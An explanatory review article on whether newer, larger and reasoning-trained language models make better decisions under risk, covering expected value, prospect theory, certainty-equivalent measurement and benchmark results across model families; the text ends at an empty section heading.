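# Does greater capability improve or worsen decision-making under risk in large language models?

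## What is a good decision under risk, and how is it measured in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. People now also use these models to make decisions, many of which involve risk, such as which of two funds a pension scheme should hold or whether a software agent should spend its owner's money on something that may not work. Economists call a choice a decision under risk when the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and a decision under uncertainty when the chooser does not.

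Researchers have tested language models on gambles that psychologists and economists designed for people, and the results have changed over the years. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that the models of that time were neither wholly human-like nor wholly rational in the economist's sense. By November 2026, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the newest models calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest. Whether this is an improvement, and whether greater capability caused it, depends on what "good decision" and "more capable" mean, and researchers use both phrases in several senses.

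### Expected value, utility and attitudes to risk

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10 tokens. A single play never yields 10 tokens, but a thousand plays will very probably yield a total close to 10,000. This is the main appeal of judging decisions by expected value.

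Expected utility is the same average taken over how much each outcome is worth to the decision-maker:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The function u need not rise in proportion to money. If a second £10,000 would change someone's life less than the first, u flattens out as x grows, and a person with such a function can turn down a gamble with the higher expected value without making any mistake. Maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which also lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. (Whether expected value is the right aim for a model that decides with someone else's money is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

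A decision-maker is risk-neutral if it is indifferent between a gamble and the gamble's expected value for sure. It is risk-averse if it prefers the sure amount, so that u(EV) > EU, and risk-seeking if it prefers the gamble, so that u(EV) < EU. To say how averse or how seeking, researchers use the certainty equivalent (CE), the sure amount at which the decision-maker is indifferent between taking it and taking the gamble. In symbols, u(CE) = EU. The risk premium expresses the gap as a share of expected value:

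risk premium = (CE − EV) / EV

The risk premium here is the sure amount a chooser values as much as a gamble, minus the gamble's expected value. It is negative for a risk-averse chooser and positive for a risk-seeking one. Many economists subtract the other way round, so anyone comparing two papers needs to check which order each one uses.

### A gamble for 20 tokens

Nobody can read a certainty equivalent off a language model directly. Mikaelson and colleagues, all of them at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, infer it from a ladder of choices. They tell the model that it is playing a choice game and offer it a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise 0) against a sure amount, which runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, they put each of the eleven choices to it 50 times and record how often it takes the sure amount. Then they fit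 an S-shaped (logistic) curve to those frequencies:

probability of taking sure amount s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

The curve crosses 50% where a + bs = 0, so the estimated certainty equivalent is −a/b.

A chooser who cares only about expected value takes the gamble when the sure amount is 5 to 9 tokens, and takes the sure amount when it is 11 or more. At 10, the two options have the same expected value, so either choice is correct. If the chooser always takes the sure amount at 10, its choices switch between 9 and 10. No amount in between is offered, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5.

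Suppose a risk-averse chooser's utility from x tokens is x^0.8, a gently flattening curve. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.5 × 20^0.8, or about 5.49. The sure amount with the same utility, called the certainty equivalent, is 8.41 tokens. This chooser still prefers the gamble to a sure 8 tokens, but prefers a sure 9 or more to the gamble. A more sharply curved utility function lowers the certainty equivalent further, to only 5 tokens for a square-root function.

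| Chooser | True certainty equivalent | Last sure amount refused | First sure amount taken | Reading from the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, u = x^0.8 | 8.41 | 8 | 9 | about 8.5 |
| Risk-neutral, takes the sure amount in a tie | 10 | 9 | 10 | about 9.5 |
| Risk-neutral, takes the gamble in a tie | 10 | 10 | 11 | about 10.5 |
| Risk-seeking, u = x^1.25 | 11.49 | 11 | 12 | about 11.5 |

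This is why Mikaelson and colleagues treat a reading of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. The risk-premium formula gives about −5% for that reading, which looks like mild risk aversion but is an artefact of whole-token steps. The ladder can also miss slight risk aversion. A slightly risk-averse chooser with utility x^0.95 has a true certainty equivalent of 9.64, yet makes the same eleven choices as a risk-neutral chooser who settles ties by taking the sure thing. For gambles in dollars, the same team used 41 sure amounts spaced at 2.5% of expected value, and these finer steps cut the artefact to about 1.25%.

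Risk premiums are also hard to compare across gambles with different spreads. If an even-odds gamble pays 9 or 11, a sensible chooser's risk premium cannot exceed 10% in either direction, but if it pays 0 or 20, the premium can reach 100%. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore report the certainty equivalent's position between the low payoff L and the high payoff H, calculated as (CE − L)/(H − L). On this scale, 0.5 is risk-neutral for any even-odds gamble, and lower values mean risk aversion.

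A switching point also doesn't show why the chooser switched. It may dislike risk, or it may have little use for more than a few tokens. Economic models often combine both in one parameter, and Mikaelson and colleagues say they did not try to separate them.

A single measurement doesn't establish that a model has a risk attitude at all. For that, the model's choices should be stable, meaning that they stay the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the wording or the order of the options. Consistency is a stricter standard, which requires the model to show the same risk attitude when the stakes, the beneficiary or the setting changes. Instability is a fault, but inconsistency may be reasonable, since a sensible adviser might be more careful with a client's life savings than with a small bet. If a model is inconsistent, though, its behaviour in the laboratory is a poor guide to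 its behaviour elsewhere.

### Prospect theory describes people

Much of the research on how language models make decisions under risk uses measures from prospect theory. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed it as an alternative to expected utility theory, which people's choices repeatedly contradicted. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended it to gambles with any number of outcomes. The theory usually includes a value curve, an extra weight on losses and a distortion of probabilities. To fit it to real choices, researchers add a parameter for randomness.

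The value curve applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, where classical theory often looks at total wealth. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, write a standard version as

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

When σ is below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, which encourages caution over gains and gambling over losses. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2 and the value curve is otherwise straight, a coin flip that might lose $100 must offer a gain of at least $200 to be worth accepting.

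Probability weighting replaces the stated probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.8, a 10% chance counts as about 14% and a 90% chance as about 84%. A 10% chance of $50 has an expected value of $5, but someone with those weights and a linear value curve would value it at about $7.20. The same person can therefore be risk-averse about likely gains and risk-seeking about unlikely ones. *Advances in Prospect Theory* reports such a pattern in experiments, and the reverse for losses. An even chance is barely distorted, counting as 48%, so the 20-token gamble could miss a large misjudgement of rare events, a limitation that Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge.

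The last parameter, β, sets how deterministic the choices are. If U(A) and U(B) are the subjective values of two options,

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−β(U(A) − U(B)))

When β is near zero, the chooser picks almost at random. When β is very high, it almost always picks the better option, even if the advantage is small. Suppose a risk-neutral chooser faces the 20-token gamble against a sure 9, with payoffs rescaled so that 20 tokens equal 1. The gamble is better by 0.05. The chooser gambles 99% of the time if β is 100, but only 62% of the time if β is 10. The certainty equivalent is 10 in both cases, so a study that reported only certainty equivalents would rate the two choosers equal, even though the one with the lower β takes the worse option 38% of the time.

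Prospect theory describes how people tend to choose, including their errors, and nobody recommends it as a way to choose, so none of these parameters is a mark of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility theory still has wide support as an account of how people ought to choose, but most researchers no longer accept it as a description of how they do.

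The fitted parameters are also easy to misinterpret. When every payoff is a loss, λ and β enter the formula only as a product, so no amount of data can separate them. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of the theory to the same human choices. The standard version gave σ = 0.04 and γ = 0.13, which would mean extreme risk aversion over gains and extreme distortion of probabilities. A version with separate β values for gains and losses gave σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.79, which is close to expected-value calculation. The two versions fitted about equally well. Notation also differs between papers. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses an exponent of 1 − σ, so there a σ of 0 is neutral and 0.87 would mean severe risk aversion.

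### Four things a study may score

The simplest standard is agreement with expected value. Ge and colleagues compare each model with "economicus", an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. An advantage of this standard is that it has a definite right answer, but it counts every departure as a failure, even when the chooser has good reason to be cautious. A plain count of right answers also ignores how much expected value each error loses. In one of their gambles, the options are a 33% chance of $100 and a 34% chance of $96, and the wrong choice gives up only 36 cents in expectation. In another, the options are an 80% chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500, and the wrong choice gives up $500.

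A chooser is coherent if its decisions are consistent with one another, whatever it wants. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests four axioms that together guarantee that some utility function could account for the choices. Completeness requires that the chooser can rank any two options or call them equal. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change their ranking.

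Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. They prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the first preference requires 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function allows both. In one 1974 experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 17 of 29 people chose this way.

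A consistently risk-averse model can pass every test of coherence without maximising expected value. A model can also be coherent in some respects but not others. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that twelve models rejected options that were strictly worse than an available alternative. But the same models' preferences shifted between prompts that should have made no difference, and their ranking of two options depended on what else was on offer, which it should not.

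Early studies often judged models by how closely their decisions resembled people's. Jia and colleagues estimated risk aversion, loss aversion and probability weighting in three commercial models from 2024 and described their behaviour as generally human-like, including a tendency to overweight small probabilities. Ross and colleagues tested one of the same models, GPT-4 Turbo, and found that it did not distort probabilities for gains but distorted them more than people do for losses. The two teams used different choice lists and weighting formulas, so I would not draw strong conclusions from either result alone. Resemblance matters a great deal to a researcher who wants simulated participants, but it has no obvious value to an investor, since a model can come to resemble people by picking up their mistakes.

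Good decisions also depend on accurate beliefs, which most gambling experiments don't test because the experimenter supplies the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, a model often has to estimate them. Suppose a model maximises expected value but believes that a 50% chance of 20 tokens is an 80% chance. It values the gamble at 16 tokens, turns down a sure 15, and loses 5 in expectation. The risk-averse chooser in the table, whose beliefs are correct, never gives up more than one token at any point on the ladder. The relevant property is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the things it assigns them to turn out true. A later section covers how calibration changes with capability.

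A model can improve on one of these standards and get worse on another. On the gambles that Ge and colleagues used, the choices of 360 people correlated at only 0.14 with those of economicus, though the conflict will be milder elsewhere because the team chose gambles on which people depart from expected value. A model that copied economicus perfectly would therefore also correlate with the people at 0.14 and score poorly on human likeness. Such a model could also be badly overconfident, stating probabilities of success higher than the actual rate, and experiments that supply the odds would not reveal it.

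Studies also differ in which models they score. Ross and colleagues first required each model to switch sensibly between options along a list of gambles, and only two of nine passed. This test keeps researchers from mistaking confused answers for a risk preference. It also removes the weakest models from the comparison, which matters a good deal when studying the effect of capability.

### Four meanings of "more capable"

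Greater capability most literally means more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A clean comparison takes models of different sizes from one family, trained by one recipe. The open Olmo 3 models come close, because their developers publish the weights and the training stages. Ge and colleagues could therefore compare a reasoning version with 7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion. Commercial models are harder to compare cleanly. Mikaelson and colleagues compare OpenAI's "nano", "mini" and full-size models, but the names indicate only their order by size, and outsiders cannot check that the training was otherwise the same. Size comparisons can also reveal inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as models grow or use more computation.

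Comparing a model with a later generation matters most to a buyer deciding whether to replace last year's model, but it is the weakest comparison for finding causes. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, the developer may have changed the size, the training text and all of the post-training. Post-training is everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text. It includes tuning on examples, tuning on human preferences and reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that score well. A trend across generations can show that behaviour changed, but hardly ever which of these changes caused it.

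Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers compare the resulting reasoning models with conversational models, which are tuned for chat and instructions without that training. The best evidence comes from matched pairs of open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart. The models in each pair share a size and family, but they can differ in more than reasoning training. For example, the conversational Olmo 3 7B started its tuning from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version.

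Researchers can vary how much computation a model uses per answer without changing the model. Tak and colleagues switch a model's "thinking" on and off, and Mikaelson and colleagues ask older models either to explain their reasoning or to give only the answer. Because the parameters stay fixed, any difference must come from what happens while the model is answering. But a model with its thinking switched off has still had reasoning training, so it is a poor substitute for a model without that training.

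The four kinds of change tend to occur together. Ge and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, as a reasoning model, with GPT-4.1, as its conversational counterpart, but the two also belong to different generations. Their Google pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also differs in product tier. Settings can differ too. Mikaelson and colleagues turned off built-in extended reasoning for their series of OpenAI generations but tested the current frontier models at each provider's default, partly because several of those models do not allow users to disable it. A difference between the two sets of results may therefore reflect the reasoning setting as much as the model.

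## Are newer and larger models closer to maximising expected value?

On simple gambles with stated odds, newer models choose the option with the higher expected value more often than the models they replaced. The evidence for an effect of size is weaker. Larger models in one OpenAI series gave steadier answers than smaller ones, but other teams found that models in a family don't consistently move towards risk neutrality as they get bigger. The most detailed data on both points come from Mikaelson and colleagues, who followed one developer's models over five generations and then compared old and new models from seven developers.

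### Five generations of OpenAI models

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the 20-token gamble to fifteen OpenAI models, spanning five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 and three sizes that the team labels nano, mini and full. They varied four features of the question that should not affect a chooser with a settled attitude to risk: the answer format (multiple choice, free text or structured data in JSON), whether the gamble came before or after the sure amount, whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time, and whether it explained its thinking before answering or gave only the answer.

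Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A perfectly risk-neutral chooser would score 9.49 on this ladder, so GPT-5.6 chose as an expected-value maximiser would. The gain in payoffs is modest. A chooser that switched cleanly at 7.57 would take a sure 8 or a sure 9 over a gamble worth 10. Across the ladder's eleven choices, it would lose 3 tokens in expectation, or 2.4% of the 125 that an expected-value maximiser would expect.

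The smaller models' certainty equivalents changed irregularly across generations. Nano's fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, so it became more risk-averse while the full-size model became less so. The nano results up to GPT-5.4, taken alone, would suggest that newer models were getting worse. Mini's rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Mikaelson and colleagues call the 10.02 risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral chooser who settled the tie at 10 tokens at random would have the same certainty equivalent. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of 9.49.

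The team also measured how much each model's answers varied, using two scores. The first is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeats of the same prompt. The second is the largest difference between certainty equivalents across versions of the question. The paper calls these measures of stability, but lower scores mean more stable answers. Larger models had lower scores in every generation, which is the clearest effect of size in the study. Scores also fell from one generation to the next, with a few reversals among the nano and mini models that the team cannot explain.

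Four models from 2026 then took a harsher version of the test, with 37 wordings of the prompt and 31 added sentences. The rewordings presented the same gamble in the style of a legal notice, a game show or a detective novel. Some of the added sentences were irrelevant ("It is a Tuesday"), while others might sway a chooser without firm preferences, such as a remark that the user's poker group would see the answer. The scores below are in tokens, and those for wordings and added sentences exclude the most variable fifth of results.

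| Model | Same prompt repeated | Different wordings | Added sentences | Sure amounts shown together or singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in Mikaelson and colleagues' figures, with the largest spread in every column, although they write in one sentence that it is substantially more stable than the others.

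The zeros are partly due to the ladder's whole-token steps. A model whose true point of indifference drifted between 9.1 and 9.9 tokens would still score zero. The other three models are steadier than Opus 5, but the test cannot detect small instabilities in them.

### Old and new models in seven families

A trend among OpenAI's models might not hold for other developers' models, so Mikaelson and colleagues paired an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The American pairs were Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. The Chinese pairs were DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro, Kimi K2 and K3, and GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.2.

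Each model first faced bare gambles, at sixteen combinations of expected value and spread. It then made 21 decisions that came with some context. Eight were token gambles with various beneficiaries and consequences, and thirteen were short scenarios, such as choosing a crop for a region in drought. The bare gambles supplied a baseline. Let f be the normalised certainty equivalent that a model's answers to bare gambles predict for a gamble of a given expected value and spread, and let u be the one it shows in a scenario with the same numbers. Then

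effect of the scenario = u − f

and a negative value means that the scenario made the model more cautious than the numbers alone would.

In six of the seven families, all but GLM, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often than its predecessor did. On bare gambles, GLM-5.2 was the most cautious of the newer models for which the team could fit a baseline. It valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $65 (a normalised certainty equivalent of 0.16). GPT-5.6 valued the same gamble at about $190, close to its expected value of $200.

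The newer models also reacted less to context overall. Scenarios shifted the older models' answers in 65 of 131 usable cases and the newer models' answers in 43 of 141. The decline came from the Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, which account for 39 of the older models' shifts and at most four of the newer models'. In the Llama, Kimi and GLM families together, the number of shifts rose from 26 to at least 39. Part of this rise occurred because Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 are more cautious than their predecessors about gambles presented without a scenario, and many of the scenarios move them back towards risk neutrality, which counts as a shift.

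Greater size does not easily explain these results. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed expected value more closely than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Google sells Flash models as a smaller and cheaper tier than Pro. Newer models are not always risk-neutral either. Claude Opus 5, which was not in any of the pairs, is strongly risk-averse in several scenarios described in a later section.

### What the models wrote when they chose the lower expected value

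An older model might choose the worse bet because it got the arithmetic wrong, never did the arithmetic, or did the arithmetic and then decided on other grounds. To find out which, Mikaelson and colleagues collected all 13,538 answers that departed from expected value in the thirteen scenarios and in the token gambles played for money.

Two language models from outside the seven families read the answers and coded the reason for each choice. These judges received the question, the reply, the option chosen and the expected values, but no information about which model wrote the reply. A third model broke ties. The team accepted a category only if the judges' agreement reached 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The accepted categories for the choices scored between 0.66 and 0.95.

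Arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where they explained up to 11%. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers in which they then chose against it, and the value was rarely wrong. The older models more often gave the scenario priority over the numbers. In the crop scenario, for example, a model can calculate that the riskier variety has the higher average yield and still recommend the safer one because a failed harvest would be so hard on farmers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 all put the scenario first in a larger share of their answers than any of the newer models did.

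The answers that did follow expected value also changed. The judges coded 6,311 of them for whether they engaged with the scenario at all. In every family, the newer model ignored the scenario more often. The increase was largest for GPT, from 35% to 93% of these answers. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the older models could already compute expected value, and that the newer ones became more inclined to act on the result and disregard everything else.

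This conclusion is well supported for most of the families but less so for GPT, which matters because the longest series of generations also comes from OpenAI. GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 52% of its departures. Over all its coded answers, the share was 54%, against 94% for GPT-5.6. So in this family the newer model both does the calculation far more often and acts on it more often. Llama 3.3 stated an expected value in just 31% of its departures. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have been able to average two numbers easily and still skipped the calculation. But their answers are not good evidence that older models calculated correctly and then chose otherwise.

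All of this relies on what the models wrote, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice. A model trained to give tidy justifications might choose an option for some other reason and then cite an expected value, and a panel of judges could not detect this from the text.

The scoring also raises a problem in one scenario, where a pension fund chooses between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The average return on the gamble is 7%, but returns compound. As GPT-5.6 worked out in some of its answers, one dollar in the gamble grows on average to

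0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16 dollars

A sure return would have to be about 8.0% to match this. If the sure fund offered 7.5%, a model that gambled would maximise expected wealth despite choosing the lower average return, but its choice would count as wrong under a simple comparison of percentages. The team found 82 answers in which a model had calculated a specialised quantity of this kind, 73 of them from newer models. These are too few to alter the general result, but they suggest that the newer models' calculations are sometimes more sophisticated than the benchmark's.

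### Does following one rule make a model stable?

In the OpenAI series, models became more stable and more risk-neutral over the same generations. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both changes occurred because models increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. If so, their certainty equivalents should move towards the expected value. They should also stop varying, because rewording a question can change a judgement about whether a gamble feels worthwhile but doesn't change the result of the calculation. Neither change would require the models to have acquired a deeper attitude to risk.

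The best evidence for this comes from changing the conditions while keeping the model the same. The early generations were closer to risk neutrality when they saw the sure amounts together rather than singly, and when they wrote out their reasoning rather than giving only an answer. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare expected values. On this account, the early models were unstable because they calculated when the format helped them to and otherwise relied on something else.

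If this explanation is right, models should also be less stable in scenarios where they are risk-averse, because there they are not maximising expected value. The team's tests supported this only in part. In scenarios where the bad outcome is simply a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, risk-averse models were indeed unstable. In three cases built for the purpose, changes to the prompt moved the normalised certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24, or up to about a quarter of the distance between the gamble's worst and best payoffs. For some scenarios, most of the movement came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximise the quantity in question.

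Other scenarios stated a consequence of the low outcome, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In these scenarios the models were just as far from expected value, but the same changes to the prompt moved them by only 0.01 to 0.06.

A hard threshold could have this effect. Suppose that regulators will seize a bank if its reserves fall below 30, and that a gamble leaves it with an equal chance of 20 or 80. A model that treats seizure as unacceptable will choose any sure amount of 30 or more over the gamble, even though the gamble averages 50. It will do so whether the question is formal or chatty and whichever option comes first. Refusing the gamble can also be rational if utility drops steeply below 30, since it can then maximise expected utility despite its lower expected value.

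Mikaelson and colleagues therefore revised their explanation. They now propose that a model is stable when the situation lets it commit to a single rule, whether that is maximising expected value or something else. When a scenario leaves unclear whether to maximise a number or show restraint, the model has to decide anew in each answer, and small changes in wording can change its choice.

The revised account fits the data better than the original, but the team arrived at it after seeing the results, tested only three cases of each kind, and calls it tentative. It is also hard to refute, because researchers can nearly always find some rule that fits stable behaviour they have already observed. A stricter test would assign the rule in advance. For instance, researchers could instruct a model to pick the option with the best worst outcome, then check whether its choices were as stable as those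 of a model that maximises expected value. Buchanan and Foster ran a fairly similar test when they trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion and found that its choices matched the targets with high precision. Their result shows that a model can be both risk-averse and precise, but it covers one kind of portfolio choice and does not show that the model's choices would stay the same under every rewording.

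If the fixed-rule explanation is right, a model's stability on one gamble is weak evidence of how it will behave on another, because the model may follow a different rule there. GPT-5.6, for example, is almost perfectly stable on the token gamble but becomes more cautious when the payoffs are large sums of money (explained in a later section).

### Size within a family

The three sizes in the OpenAI series differ by an undisclosed amount, so other comparisons of size are useful. The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested include three pairs that differ in size but belong to the same generation. Each model chose between investment portfolios, knowing only the expected return μ and the standard deviation σ of each, both in percentage points. The researchers described its choices with the function

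V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β is zero for a chooser who cares only about expected return and rises with risk aversion. They also checked whether a third portfolio, clearly worse than one already on offer, altered the relative odds of choosing the original two. A model that passes the check perfectly scores 1.

| Smaller and larger model | β, smaller | β, larger | Irrelevant option, smaller | Irrelevant option, larger |
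|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.920 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.644 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.586 | 0.301 |

The larger Llama is less risk-averse than the smaller one, the two Qwen models are equally risk-averse to three decimal places, and GPT-4o is more risk-averse than GPT-4o mini. The last difference is large enough to change the choice of portfolio. With these values of β, GPT-4o would prefer a portfolio with a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation to one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, and GPT-4o mini would prefer the reverse. In all three pairs, the larger model did worse on the check with the irrelevant option.

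The test format may account for much of the difference between these results and the steady improvement in the OpenAI series. Buchanan and Foster required each model to answer at once with a single letter, so it could not write out a calculation. The early GPT models were also more risk-averse when they could give only an answer. If larger models do better mainly because they make better use of an opportunity to calculate, size should bring little benefit in a test without that opportunity, as was the case here. Three pairs are not enough to settle the point.

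### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

A separate line of research asks whether more capable models have more coherent preferences, whatever those preferences are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that they do. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, over many pairs. It then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean m and variance s² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

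P(x preferred to y) = Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fitted utilities correctly predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking describes the model's preferences well.

The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, but they ordered the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. Their evidence is therefore about general capability, which depends on more than the number of parameters.

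They also tested the expected-utility property, which holds if the utility a model assigns to a lottery equals the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, both for lotteries with stated odds and for uncertain events, such as an election, where the model had to supply the odds itself. For the uncertain events, the correlation between exam score and the gap was about −0.68.

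This evidence concerns expected utility, so it does not directly show whether models maximise expected value. Greater capability could make models more coherent in this sense while leaving them as risk-averse as before.

Later studies have qualified the finding. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argued that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test, and that a coherent chooser's preferences should extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the original list and wrote seven versions of each, in which the feature that makes the outcome desirable gets steadily stronger. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should not become less likely to choose that outcome as it improves. The score is the share of seven-step sequences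 in which the model's rate of choosing the outcome never falls.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 nano scored 25.3%, mini 54.1% and the full-size model 41.3%. With reasoning on, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Mini scored higher than the full-size model both times, so coherence did not rise steadily with size.

The test is strict in that each rate comes from only 20 answers, so one stray answer can break a sequence. But it is also lenient, because a flat sequence passes. The researchers ask each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would choose every version exactly half the time and get a perfect score. The percentages alone are a rough guide to which of two models has more coherent values, and Ajayi and colleagues added other measures of trend to help interpret the results.

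The original measure is now much less useful for distinguishing between models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven recent models on preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion parameters, scored 93.6%, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4%. The relation that Mazeika and colleagues found may have held mainly among older models, some of which were too weak to answer consistently.

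A model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may still not act on that ranking. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a 2026 study that inferred preferences from models' choices and found only moderate coherence. Choices matter more than stated rankings in financial decisions, so this finding is a reason for caution about the high figures.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim about size in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, where they found that larger models were more rational overall. Their benchmark combines logic problems and economic games with questionnaires on traits such as emotional control and enjoyment of thinking. It assesses attitudes to risk partly with a questionnaire designed for people. A model could therefore score higher on this benchmark without getting better at choosing between gambles.

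### Other odds, and the problem of reasoning

Every gamble in the benchmark of Mikaelson and colleagues has even odds, so their results may not hold at other odds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, varied the odds. They adapted the Cambridge Gambling Task, a standard psychological test, for five models and 120 people. The player sees ten boxes in two colours, one of which hides a coin, and stakes some of its points on the colour of the right box. The split between the colours runs from 6:4 to 9:1. If a winning bet pays the amount staked and a losing bet forfeits it, a stake b with a probability p of winning has an expected gain of

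b(2p − 1)

The expected gain from a bet is positive whenever the probability of winning, p, is above a half, and it grows in proportion to the stake. A player who wants the highest expected score should therefore bet as much as possible on the likelier colour, even at 6:4.

OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to maximising expected value. They staked about 90% at every split and had the highest scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked over 60%. GPT-4o generally staked less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30%, so it scored lower than the human players. All five models picked the likelier colour nearly every time, while the human players did so less often, particularly at 6:4. The models' scores differed mainly because of how much they staked. Mikaelson and colleagues found something similar in their older models, which usually identified the option with the higher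 expected value but often did not choose it.

Li and colleagues extend the evidence beyond even-odds gambles, but only to probabilities between 60% and 90%. Neither team tested small chances of very large gains or losses, which worry people most about autonomous systems.

The two models that came closest to maximising expected value in this task, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were also the only reasoning models among the five. The comparison of seven families also makes it hard to separate the effect of reasoning from that of newer models, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are conversational models and some of their newer rivals reason at length by default. Mikaelson and colleagues left built-in reasoning off throughout the OpenAI series, and the full-size models still moved to risk neutrality, so extended reasoning during the task cannot be the whole explanation. But switching reasoning off does not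 undo the training for it, and the full-size certainty equivalent rose by 1.92 tokens between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6, with 1.72 of that rise coming in the step from GPT-4.1, a conversational model, to GPT-5.1, a reasoning model.

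## What does training for reasoning change?

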